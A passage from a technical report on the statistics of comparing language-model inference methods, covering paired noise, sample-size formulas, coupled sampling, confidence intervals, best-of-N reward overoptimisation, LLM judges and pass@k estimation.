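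Paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the variance from data noise was typically less than a quarter of the variance from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so pairing cancels most of the variation from question difficulty. The same probably holds for two instructions given to the same model, although Wang compared models, not instructions.

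For the 164 problems of HumanEval and models that solve about half of them, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

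A result has p < 0.05 if two equally good methods would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Pairing and averaging together reduce the difference needed to reach p < 0.05 from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps much more after pairing because most of the remaining noise comes from prediction.

With one answer per question, Wang found that the total variance of a paired difference follows a simple rule on many tests:

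Var[A − B] ≈ p(1 − p)

When two methods are scored right or wrong on the same prompts, the variance of the per-prompt difference is nearly the share of prompts on which one method succeeds and the other fails. Two methods with 30% accuracy would disagree on about 21% of prompts, giving a variance of about 0.21. On separate sets of prompts, the variance would be 2p(1 − p), or 0.42 in this example, where p is the accuracy, which should be roughly equal for the two methods. Pairing therefore reduces the noise about as much as doubling the number of prompts.

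The rule follows from a simple model of prompt difficulty. Suppose both methods solve a given prompt with the same probability u. Then the probability that exactly one succeeds is 2u(1 − u). If u varies across prompts according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most prompts are either very easy or very hard, the average of 2u(1 − u) is exactly p(1 − p). Wang found that this distribution fits real results well.

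Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the total of 0.34 in the worked example describes a noisier pair of methods than the rule predicts. The methods in such a pair disagree on at least a third of the prompts, which could happen if a rewriter helps on many questions and hurts on many others.

Wang also notes that the rule fails on multiple-choice tests where the models are close to guessing, and for two SWE-bench leaderboard entries that used a fixed filter where other systems would have queried the model again.

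### How many prompts a comparison needs

To plan a test, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and how often the test should detect it. That probability is the power, and 80% is a common choice. A real difference exactly as large as the p < 0.05 threshold would pass only about half the time, so 80% power takes more prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var[A − B] / δ² ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / δ²

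At p = 0.30, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 660 prompts, 2 points takes about 4,100, and 1 point takes about 16,500. At this accuracy, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K would be enough to detect a difference of about 3.5 points.

Comparing two one-query methods on 4,100 prompts takes 8,200 queries, which cost about $360 at the earlier price of 4.4 cents per query. Finding 4,100 suitable prompts with reliable scores may therefore be harder than paying for the responses.

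The formula with p(1 − p) may fail for scores from a reward model. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, where the mean determines the variance of a single score. A reward model's scores can have any variance for a given mean, and a few prompts with extreme scores can account for most of it. For such scores, the evaluator should measure Var[A − B] in a pilot test and use it in the first version of the formula.

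The four robotics scores from the first example had a standard deviation of about 2.7. If that spread were typical for both of the one-query methods being compared, prediction noise alone would give Var[A − B] ≈ 14.4. Detecting an average difference of 1.5 would then take at least 50 prompts, and detecting 0.5 would take at least 450. Data noise would raise both prompt counts. More prompts would not help if the reward model scored one method higher for the wrong reasons.

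When the true reward is a human preference, people usually see one response from each method and pick the better one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives n ≈ 2.63/δ² judgements for 90% power, where δ is now the distance of the win rate from 50%. A method that wins 56% of the time needs about 730 judgements. This is a best case because the formula leaves out ties. The number also depends heavily on the guess for δ. If the 56% came from a pilot with 50 judgements, its standard error would be 7 points, so the true win rate could be 53%, which would need about 2,900 judgements.

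Lee examined comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors judge anonymous responses. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgements, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. By the formula, detecting a difference that small takes at least 260 judgements, so a test that finds no significant difference between such models may have been too small. Lee also proves that when the difference is small on every kind of prompt, choosing prompts more cleverly can't substantially reduce the number of judgements needed.

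### Giving both methods the same random numbers

A language model's sampler picks each token using random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving two models the same random numbers, which can reduce prediction noise without adding runs.

The sampler draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's log probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If both models start from the same random seed, they get the same random numbers at each step, so they pick the same token whenever they assign the same probabilities. Sharing a seed doesn't change how often each model produces any given response.

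The simplest case is comparing two identical copies of a model. If the copies use independent random numbers, one will get some prompts right that the other gets wrong, and it may take many prompts to see that neither is better. When they share random numbers, their responses are identical, so the difference is zero from the first prompt.

For models that are not identical, the gain depends on the covariance of their scores, which measures how far they succeed and fail together. On any one prompt,

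Var<sub>independent</sub>[A − B] = Var<sub>coupled</sub>[A − B] + 2 Cov<sub>coupled</sub>[A, B]

Coupling therefore reduces prediction noise whenever the covariance is positive, but it does not change data noise. If coupling removed three quarters of the prediction variance in the worked example with 300 prompts and one run each, the standard error would fall from 3.4 points to 2.0. That is lower than the standard error with 600 prompts and independent runs.

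Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling on small open models. When they compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, coupling needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same accuracy. The reduction was up to 75% for very similar models, but essentially zero for very different ones because their scores were no longer correlated.

The method requires a shared vocabulary because each random number belongs to a particular token. The evaluator must also control the sampler, which the car manufacturer typically can't do through a text-only interface, but the provider could run the comparison for its customers. Comparing two instructions on one model meets the vocabulary requirement, but different instructions can lead to very different token probabilities, and the experiments did not test how much of the saving would remain.

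Coupling never changes the expected difference between two average scores, but it can change win rates. Suppose one model gives the better of two possible answers with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.4. With independent random numbers, the first wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and loses 20%. With coupling, it wins 10% and never loses, because whenever the weaker model gives the better answer, the stronger one does too. The margin is 10 percentage points in both cases, but coupling raises the share of ties from 50% to 90%.

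With three or more models, this can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts and these probabilities of the preferred answer:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 0.40 | 1.00 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| m₂ | 0.48 | 0.90 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| m₃ | 0.50 | 0.89 | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model m₁ comes last with independent random numbers and first with coupling. It also gives the preferred answer most often, 70% of the time against 69% and 69.5% for the other two models. In this example, the rankings disagree because both procedures ignore ties. If each tie counted as half a win, both would produce the same ranking.

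A similar effect appeared when GPT-4o judged responses to 500 user questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a slightly compressed version of it tied for first place with independent generation, but only the original ranked first with coupling. A report of win rates should therefore state how the evaluator generated the responses and counted ties.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

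Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. In theory, the model always picks the most probable token at temperature 0, so prediction noise should disappear.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, using the example of a true-or-false test. At the normal temperature, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong on the rest. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance rises to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't help an evaluator who runs each question once, and it increases the noise for one who would otherwise have averaged several runs.

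The measurements fit this account. When Ning and colleagues gave a model the same documents at two temperatures, repeated answers disagreed 14.3% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 3.4% at temperature 0. The standard error of the comparison was nearly the same, at 2.36 and 2.38 points respectively. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found mostly prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was similar.

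A lower temperature can also change the score itself. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. If users will get the model at temperature 1, the score at temperature 0 doesn't measure the performance they will see.

### Intervals for small test sets

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small tests to see how often such intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

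The problem is most obvious when a method gets everything right. After 20 correct answers to 20 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy and z = 1.96. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand performed about as well.

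For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared it with other methods on 15 to 100 prompts and preferred an older formula by Bonett and Price, which had better coverage in the worst cases and was much faster to compute. The formula adds one win to each side and increases the number of prompts from n to n + 2 before computing the difference and its standard error.

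Suppose methods A and B are tested on the same 30 prompts. A is right and B wrong on four of them, and B is never right where A is wrong. The observed difference is 13 points, and the usual interval runs from about 1 to 25 points, so A looks significantly better. The Bonett–Price interval runs from about −2 to 27 points and includes zero. The second result is more sensible because, when two equally good methods differ on four prompts, there is a one in eight chance that the same method will be right on all four.

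Both papers warn against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results. With few prompts, these samples contain too little of the population's variety. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and for paired right-or-wrong results, none reached 95% coverage even with 100 prompts. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 prompts.

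For continuous scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends the logit-t method. The simulations did not focus on raw reward scores, such as −6.5, which have no fixed limits. Arawjo also leaves testing intervals for several runs per prompt to later work, so an evaluator with 40 prompts and two runs each has less guidance than one who ran each prompt once.

All these formulas assume the prompts are independent. Many test sets contain groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one passage or translations of one question. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when accounting for the groups. If the manufacturer's 600 test questions came from only 60 drivers, the real uncertainty could be much larger than the formula gives for 600 independent prompts. Entering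 two runs on each of 300 prompts as 600 separate prompts also wrongly treats related results as independent.

### When each run is expensive

An agent may make dozens of model calls on one task, so evaluators often run each task only once. To measure how much scores vary between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and agent software on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times. The highest and lowest overall scores from the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Someone who ran the benchmark only once could have reported either the highest or the lowest score.

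Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the runs identical, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still vary. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. These calculations include only prediction noise. If the data variance were 0.04, as in the worked example, it would add a standard error of 0.9 points on 500 tasks, and more runs would not reduce it. After 36 runs, an evaluator could be fairly sure which agent is better on these 500 tasks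 but still not know which would be better on another 500.

In other agent tests, too, the overall score can be stable while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one system on 32 test cases. The system passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, while results on the other 16 changed between runs. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but if two systems with that much variation each ran once, a gap of less than about 2.6 points could easily be due to chance.

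*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses the opposite design, running each configuration 52 times on a single coding task. This shows in detail how much the finished program varies, but only for that task.

Some newer benchmarks repeat their most important runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, includes three complete runs for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Across these runs, the grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, on a scale where gaps of 0.05 separate the tiers. The standard deviation was about 0.025 for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whose grades differed by 0.001 in the main results. Even if each model's grade were averaged over three runs, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.02, twenty times the difference, without counting the variation from the choice of applications.

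## Choosing the score that decides the comparison

More prompts and more runs reduce the random error in a comparison, but they can't correct a score that favours one method. This happens most often when the same reward model picks the response and grades the result. Suppose the car manufacturer compares best-of-2 with a single response and reports the average reward model score of each. Best-of-2 would win even if the scores were random numbers, because the larger of two random numbers is on average higher than a single one.

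### Selecting and grading with the same score

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. Best-of-2 gains 0.564 standard deviations, as before, so it raises the score by 0.564 × √2 ≈ 0.80. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average only half of this increase, 0.40, is a gain in true quality.

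| N | Gain in the score | Gain in true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The overstated share is half at every N, but the absolute overstatement grows with N. With other variances, the share is σ²<sub>error</sub> / (σ²<sub>quality</sub> + σ²<sub>error</sub>). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula with the same structure for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best.

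Judging responses by the score used to select them also inflates win rates, but less. Best-of-2 beats a fresh response 66.7% of the time when judged by that score, compared with 61.5% when judged by true quality under the same normal model.

Grading on new prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the reward model makes the same kinds of error there. Bastani and Bastani (2026) describe a similar failure outside language models in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. Analysts often use a model fitted to data to estimate how much a decision rule would help. Such estimates showed gains of around 60% when the true effect was zero, and splitting the data did not prevent this.

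One-query comparisons avoid this inflation because the methods don't select on the final score. The reward model may still have a bias, such as a preference for long answers, but the methods haven't searched for responses that exploit it.

The inflation returns if the developers trained a prefilter to imitate the grading model. Some rewordings may lead to a style of answer that the grader overrates, and the prefilter will learn to pick them. Suppose that true quality and the grader's error vary equally from one rewording to another, and that the prefilter predicts the grader's average scores perfectly. Choosing among 100 rewordings would then produce an apparent gain of 3.55 and a true gain of 1.77 from a single response query, as in the last row of the table. A less accurate prefilter would reduce both gains, but if its mistakes were random, half of the apparent gain would still be error.

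Developers can also inflate a one-query result by using the test prompts to choose the method. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two systems with identical true performance but different numbers of candidate versions. Reporting the best candidate's score on the data used to choose it inflated the result by 1.5 percentage points with 3 candidates and 4.0 with 50. New prompts do help here, because the inflation comes from luck with the particular test items. Scoring on held-out items kept the bias within 0.4 points.

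Even a single candidate's score can be misleading if the developers report it only when it looks better than the old version's. Suppose a new instruction lowers accuracy by 2 points and the test has a standard error of 2 points. The instruction will look like an improvement 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the measured change in those cases is too high by about 3 points on average, so a harmful instruction appears to gain about 1 point.

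### When more selection makes the answers worse

In the normal model, true quality rises with N without limit. With real reward models, it can peak and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising, as Schweisthal and colleagues found on GSM8K. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. It happens when the reward model's errors are worst among the highest-scoring responses, which are often unlike its training data.

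Suppose a response's true reward equals its percentile in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of responses have a true reward of 0. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of N/(N+1) × 0.95<sup>N+1</sup>.

| N | Average percentile by proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.52 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.39 |
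| 50 | 98% | 0.07 |

The best choice of N is 4, and best-of-16 is worse than a single response. An evaluator who saw only the middle column would instead choose the largest N available.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose tuning N to the peak. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards, which can come from storage. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles u, estimates the true reward r(u) at each percentile, and solves

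∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u<sup>N−1</sup> du = 0

The left side is the rate at which the true reward changes with N, so it is zero at the peak. In the example above, the solution is 3.94, which rounds to 4.

Khalaf and colleagues state that any bounded true reward has at most one peak or trough as N varies. This is too general. Suppose responses are correct if they fall below the 80th percentile of the proxy score or between the 99th and the 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy is then 81% at N = 1, 20% at N = 10, 94% at N = 500 and below 1% at N = 50,000. There is only one peak if the true reward rises and then falls along the proxy ranking, as in the table. Without that assumption, an evaluator should check the whole range of N under consideration.

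In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring ones. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, a tuned method that sometimes returned a lower-scoring response earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at N of about 50. In a more realistic experiment, they used an established reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller models on its preferences. With some of these small models, true reward also rose and then fell. They report that tuning also helped on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests with checkable answers, using reward models with 8 billion parameters.

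### Coverage and pessimism

How much selection can achieve depends on the reference model as well as the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues describe the reference model's part as coverage. For a better policy π*, they define

C = E<sub>y∼π*</sub> [ π*(y|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) ]

If π* produces only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model does, then C is one divided by the reference model's success rate. C is about 3.3 for a problem the reference model solves 30% of the time and 1,000 for a problem it solves once in a thousand tries. A lower C means better coverage.

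Huang and colleagues then bound how far best-of-N falls short of π*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

C/N + √N × ε

where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses from the reference model. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second rises because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely, including those that the reward model badly overrates. The N that balances the two terms grows as (C/ε)<sup>2/3</sup>.

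Even with that N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε<sup>2/3</sup>, where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. If the error became eight times smaller, this shortfall would become four times smaller for best-of-N and eight times smaller for the best method.

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, trusts high scores less. It gives each response a weight of

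w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β)

and sets the threshold λ so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. For the four robotics scores, −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5, setting β = 1 gives λ = −3.9. The method then aims to return the best response 90% of the time and the second-best 10% of the time. With β = 5, all four responses have a chance and the best has only 43%. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and once β is fixed, a larger N can't push the worst-case guarantee lower.

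To test this, Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each problem and drew samples of 8,192 from them. The table gives results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K as relative changes in accuracy from a single response, with standard errors of about 2 points.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
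| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-8,192 was worse than no selection, and pessimism turned the loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM, pessimism reduced the benefit of selection. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because it uses the best β for that method but a single, very large N for best-of-N. When Huang and colleagues tuned N too, the two methods performed about equally well.

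### The reply based on win rate

Sriraman and Block object to judging best-of-N by average true reward. Where answers aren't simply right or wrong, people usually say only which of two responses they prefer, so a numerical true reward may not exist. Squared error is also an odd way to measure a reward model used to select responses, because multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the squared error but leaves every choice the same.

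They therefore use win rate and the pairwise error described earlier (how often the proxy misorders two responses). By these measures, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that the pessimistic method can do far worse than simply returning a random response from the top 1/M of the sample. With N = 100 and M = 10, for example, this simpler method picks one of the ten highest-scoring responses at random. These results are theoretical, without experiments.

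The disagreement comes mainly from rare responses. In the examples where best-of-N does poorly on average reward, the proxy reward differs greatly from the true reward on a few unlikely responses. A win rate counts each of these as one loss, however bad it is. For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent and the two papers' results agree. For graded answers, the better measure depends on the use. Win rate may suit a writing assistant, but the car manufacturer should also look at averages and worst cases, because an in-car assistant that is slightly better 99% of the time and dangerous 1% of the time would have an excellent win rate.

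Sriraman and Block agree that a large N can still lead to reward hacking. Their proof also shows that the win rate by the proxy score and the true win rate differ by at most N times the pairwise error. If the reward model misorders 5% of pairs, best-of-2 has a true win rate of at least 56.7%. At the normal model's error rate of 25%, the bound guarantees only 16.7%, although the true win rate is 61.5%.

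### What carries over to two queries

Overoptimisation is mostly a danger at large N. If one response in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest score of all, best-of-2 returns it for about 2 in 10,000 prompts, while best-of-8,192 returns it for 56% of prompts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise found that model judges of research agents were less reliable at finding the one good run among several flawed ones than at comparing isolated pairs.

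Best-of-2 can still do harm, but only if the reward model misranks ordinary pairs of responses. When answers are either right or wrong, the reward model has to do worse than chance at picking the right one. When answers are graded, best-of-2 can also do harm if the reward model makes its mistakes on the pairs with the largest differences in quality. With a limit of two queries, tuning N only requires checking whether best-of-2 beats a single response.

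The new methods add little at this budget. The top-1/M rule is the same as best-of-N when N is no larger than M. The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism requires enough samples to estimate λ, and two are too few. Huang and colleagues also prove that when N is below about 1/ε, there are problems on which every selection method falls short by roughly 1/N. At N = 2, a lack of good responses can therefore matter more than errors in the reward model.

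Grading responses with the same score used to select them already inflates the results substantially at N = 2, so a two-query comparison needs a separate grader even when there is no sign of overoptimisation.

### Exact checks and held-out reward models

An exact check, where one exists, is usually the best grader. A mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with a test suite can be graded without a reward model. The check must still match the goal, since faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. If a method selects programs by running tests, the evaluation should use different tests.

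For open-ended answers, the simplest substitute is a held-out reward model, one that played no part in selection. How well this works depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If its errors have correlation c with those of the selecting model, the normal model gives

measured gain at N = 2 ≈ 0.40 × (1 + c)

The measured gain is the true 0.40 when the errors are unrelated, 0.60 when c = 0.5, and back to 0.80 when c = 1. Two reward models trained on the same preference data, or built on the same language model, probably share many errors, so a held-out model should use different preference data and a different language model.

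### A model as judge

A general-purpose language model can also grade responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had generally poor responses. A paired comparison subtracts these prompt effects, so the lower correlation is the relevant one.

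Within a prompt, a 10-point difference in the reference labels corresponded to an average difference of only 1.8 points in GPT-5's scores. A judge used only for grading can therefore make a real difference between methods look smaller and harder to detect. Selecting by GPT-5's scores captured 21% of the gain a perfect selector would achieve over random choice.

One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg instead had it pick the better response in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%. The share of the possible best-of-2 gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%, though 500 easy pairs raised the overall figures somewhat. Direct comparison is worth trying both for best-of-2 selection and for grading two methods, but not with the same judge in both roles.

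The verdict in a direct comparison can depend on which response the judge sees first. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) showed GPT-4o each pair twice, with the order swapped. They discarded 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard, two sets of user requests, because the verdict changed. GPT-4o is an old model and gave its verdicts without explanation, so newer judges may do better. Either way, the evaluator can guard against this by running both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

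For right-or-wrong judgements, the evaluator can correct the average using a sample of human labels, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p̂ of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

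θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A method with 30% accuracy would appear to have 48%, and one with 51% would appear to have 61%. The 21-point gap between them would appear to be less than 13 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both methods. A prompt rewriter, for example, might produce wrong answers that sound more convincing. If the judge accepted 33% of the rewriter's wrong answers and 30% of the other method's, the rewriter would appear 2.1 points better even if both methods were 30% accurate. Adding test prompts would only make this false difference look more certain.

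Calibrating the judge separately for each method removes the bias but adds noise. In this example, with 150 human-labelled answers per method, the corrected difference would have a standard error of about 7 points from uncertainty about the share of wrong answers the judge accepts alone. That is far too large for comparing two similar one-query methods.

### Human preference

When the goal is to please users, their preferences are the true reward, and the main problem is collecting enough judgements. By Lee's earlier formula, distinguishing a best-of-2 method from a single response would take about 95 judgements at the maximum win rate of 66.7%, and about 200 at the normal model's true win rate of 61.5%. Two methods with the same budget are likely to be closer than that, so comparing them would take more judgements.

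Many model comparisons in existing data are close. Among the pairs of models that Lee examined on MT-Bench, a curated set of conversations, a tenth had win rates within 4.7 points of 50%. Detecting a difference that small takes at least nearly 1,200 judgements. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can see them run, 41% of comparisons were within 10 points of an even split.

Lee recommends a pilot with 30 to 100 judgements, not counting ties. If the win rate is within about 5 points of 50%, the full study will typically need around a thousand judgements. With only 300, the manufacturer could reliably detect a win rate of about 59% or more, but could easily miss a smaller improvement.

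## Estimating performance from stored responses

Grading responses is often the most expensive part of a comparison, so reusing the grades makes sense. Best-of-N suits this because its candidates are independent draws from the reference model. Two stored responses to a prompt, picked at random, are as good a sample for best-of-2 as two new ones. How an evaluator can use the stored responses depends on how many of them have a true reward.

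### When every stored response has a true reward

Suppose the evaluator has m stored responses to a prompt, each with a proxy score and a true reward. A simple way to estimate best-of-2 performance is to split the responses into pairs and average the true rewards of those with the higher proxy score in each pair. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a method that makes fuller use of the responses. It estimates best-of-N performance by averaging the true reward of the response with the highest proxy score over every subset of size N.

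The evaluator doesn't have to list the subsets. After sorting the responses from lowest to highest proxy score, response i wins a subset only if the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

V̂<sub>N</sub> = Σ<sub>i=N…m</sub> [ C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N) ] × r*<sub>i</sub>

where r*<sub>i</sub> is the true reward of response i. Each subset has the same distribution as N new draws, so the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average.

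For example, suppose four responses have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and true rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The fourth response has the highest proxy score, but the second and third have higher true rewards.

| N | Weight on score 1 (wrong) | Weight on score 2 (right) | Weight on score 3 (right) | Weight on score 4 (wrong) | Estimated value | Value with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
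| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second query gains nothing here. Of the six pairs, two have a right winner and a wrong loser, two have the reverse, and two contain equally good responses. In general,

V̂<sub>2</sub> − V̂<sub>1</sub> = ½ × average of (winner's true reward − loser's true reward)

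over all pairs.

The formula uses one score to select a response and another to grade it, which avoids the inflation caused by using the same score for both. *WebGPT* selected with one reward model and graded with a second, and its estimates predicted human preference well up to N = 64. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same estimator, selecting with a proxy reward model and grading with a "gold" reward model in place of the true reward.

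The 512 stored responses form 130,816 pairs, but these overlap heavily and should not be counted as independent samples. If each response is right 30% of the time and the selector is perfect, the variance from sampling responses is 0.250 with one pair, 0.125 with two separate pairs, and 0.110 with all six pairs from the same four responses, so using every pair helps only a little. The evaluator should average the pairs within each prompt first and then compute the standard error from the variation across the n prompts.

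### The connection with pass@k

Programmers who test coding models will recognise the last column of the table as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. The k there is a query budget, which is N in this report's notation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by storing 200 programs per problem, counting the number c that passed the tests, and computing

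pass@N = 1 − C(m − c, N) / C(m, N)

The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no correct response. For the four responses above, two of which are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. This is the subset average for a selector that uses the true reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for continuous rewards. It has the same weights as the *WebGPT* formula and equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1.

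Pass@k is an upper limit on what a method could achieve by choosing one of k responses. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an early coding model solved 37.7% of problems when it generated one program per problem. When it generated 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems, but choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%.

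Computing 1 − (1 − p̂)<sup>N</sup> from the estimated single-response success rate p̂ gives too low an estimate on average when N > 1. For the four responses, it gives 0.75 instead of 0.83. The formula is equivalent to drawing from the stored responses with replacement, so it sometimes counts the same response as two attempts. At N = 2, the estimate is too low by p(1 − p)/m on average, where m is the number of stored responses. With p = 0.30, that is 5 percentage points for four stored responses and 1 point for twenty. A method with more stored responses would therefore look better than an equally good one with fewer.

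*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer than k graded responses. For example, pass@2 is 50% for a model that always solves the same half of its prompts and 75% for a model with a 50% chance on every prompt, but as discussed earlier, it takes two runs to tell these models apart.

Estimating best-of-2 with a proxy score takes less information, because the evaluator can tell which response wins without knowing any true rewards. One graded response per prompt is then enough if the evaluator also has ungraded ones. HedgeTune, the tuning procedure of Khalaf and colleagues, doesn't take advantage of this.

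### Off-policy evaluation

The car manufacturer probably has only one true reward per question, because the assistant gives the driver one answer and the driver's reaction shows how good that answer was. Nobody knows how the driver would have reacted to another answer.

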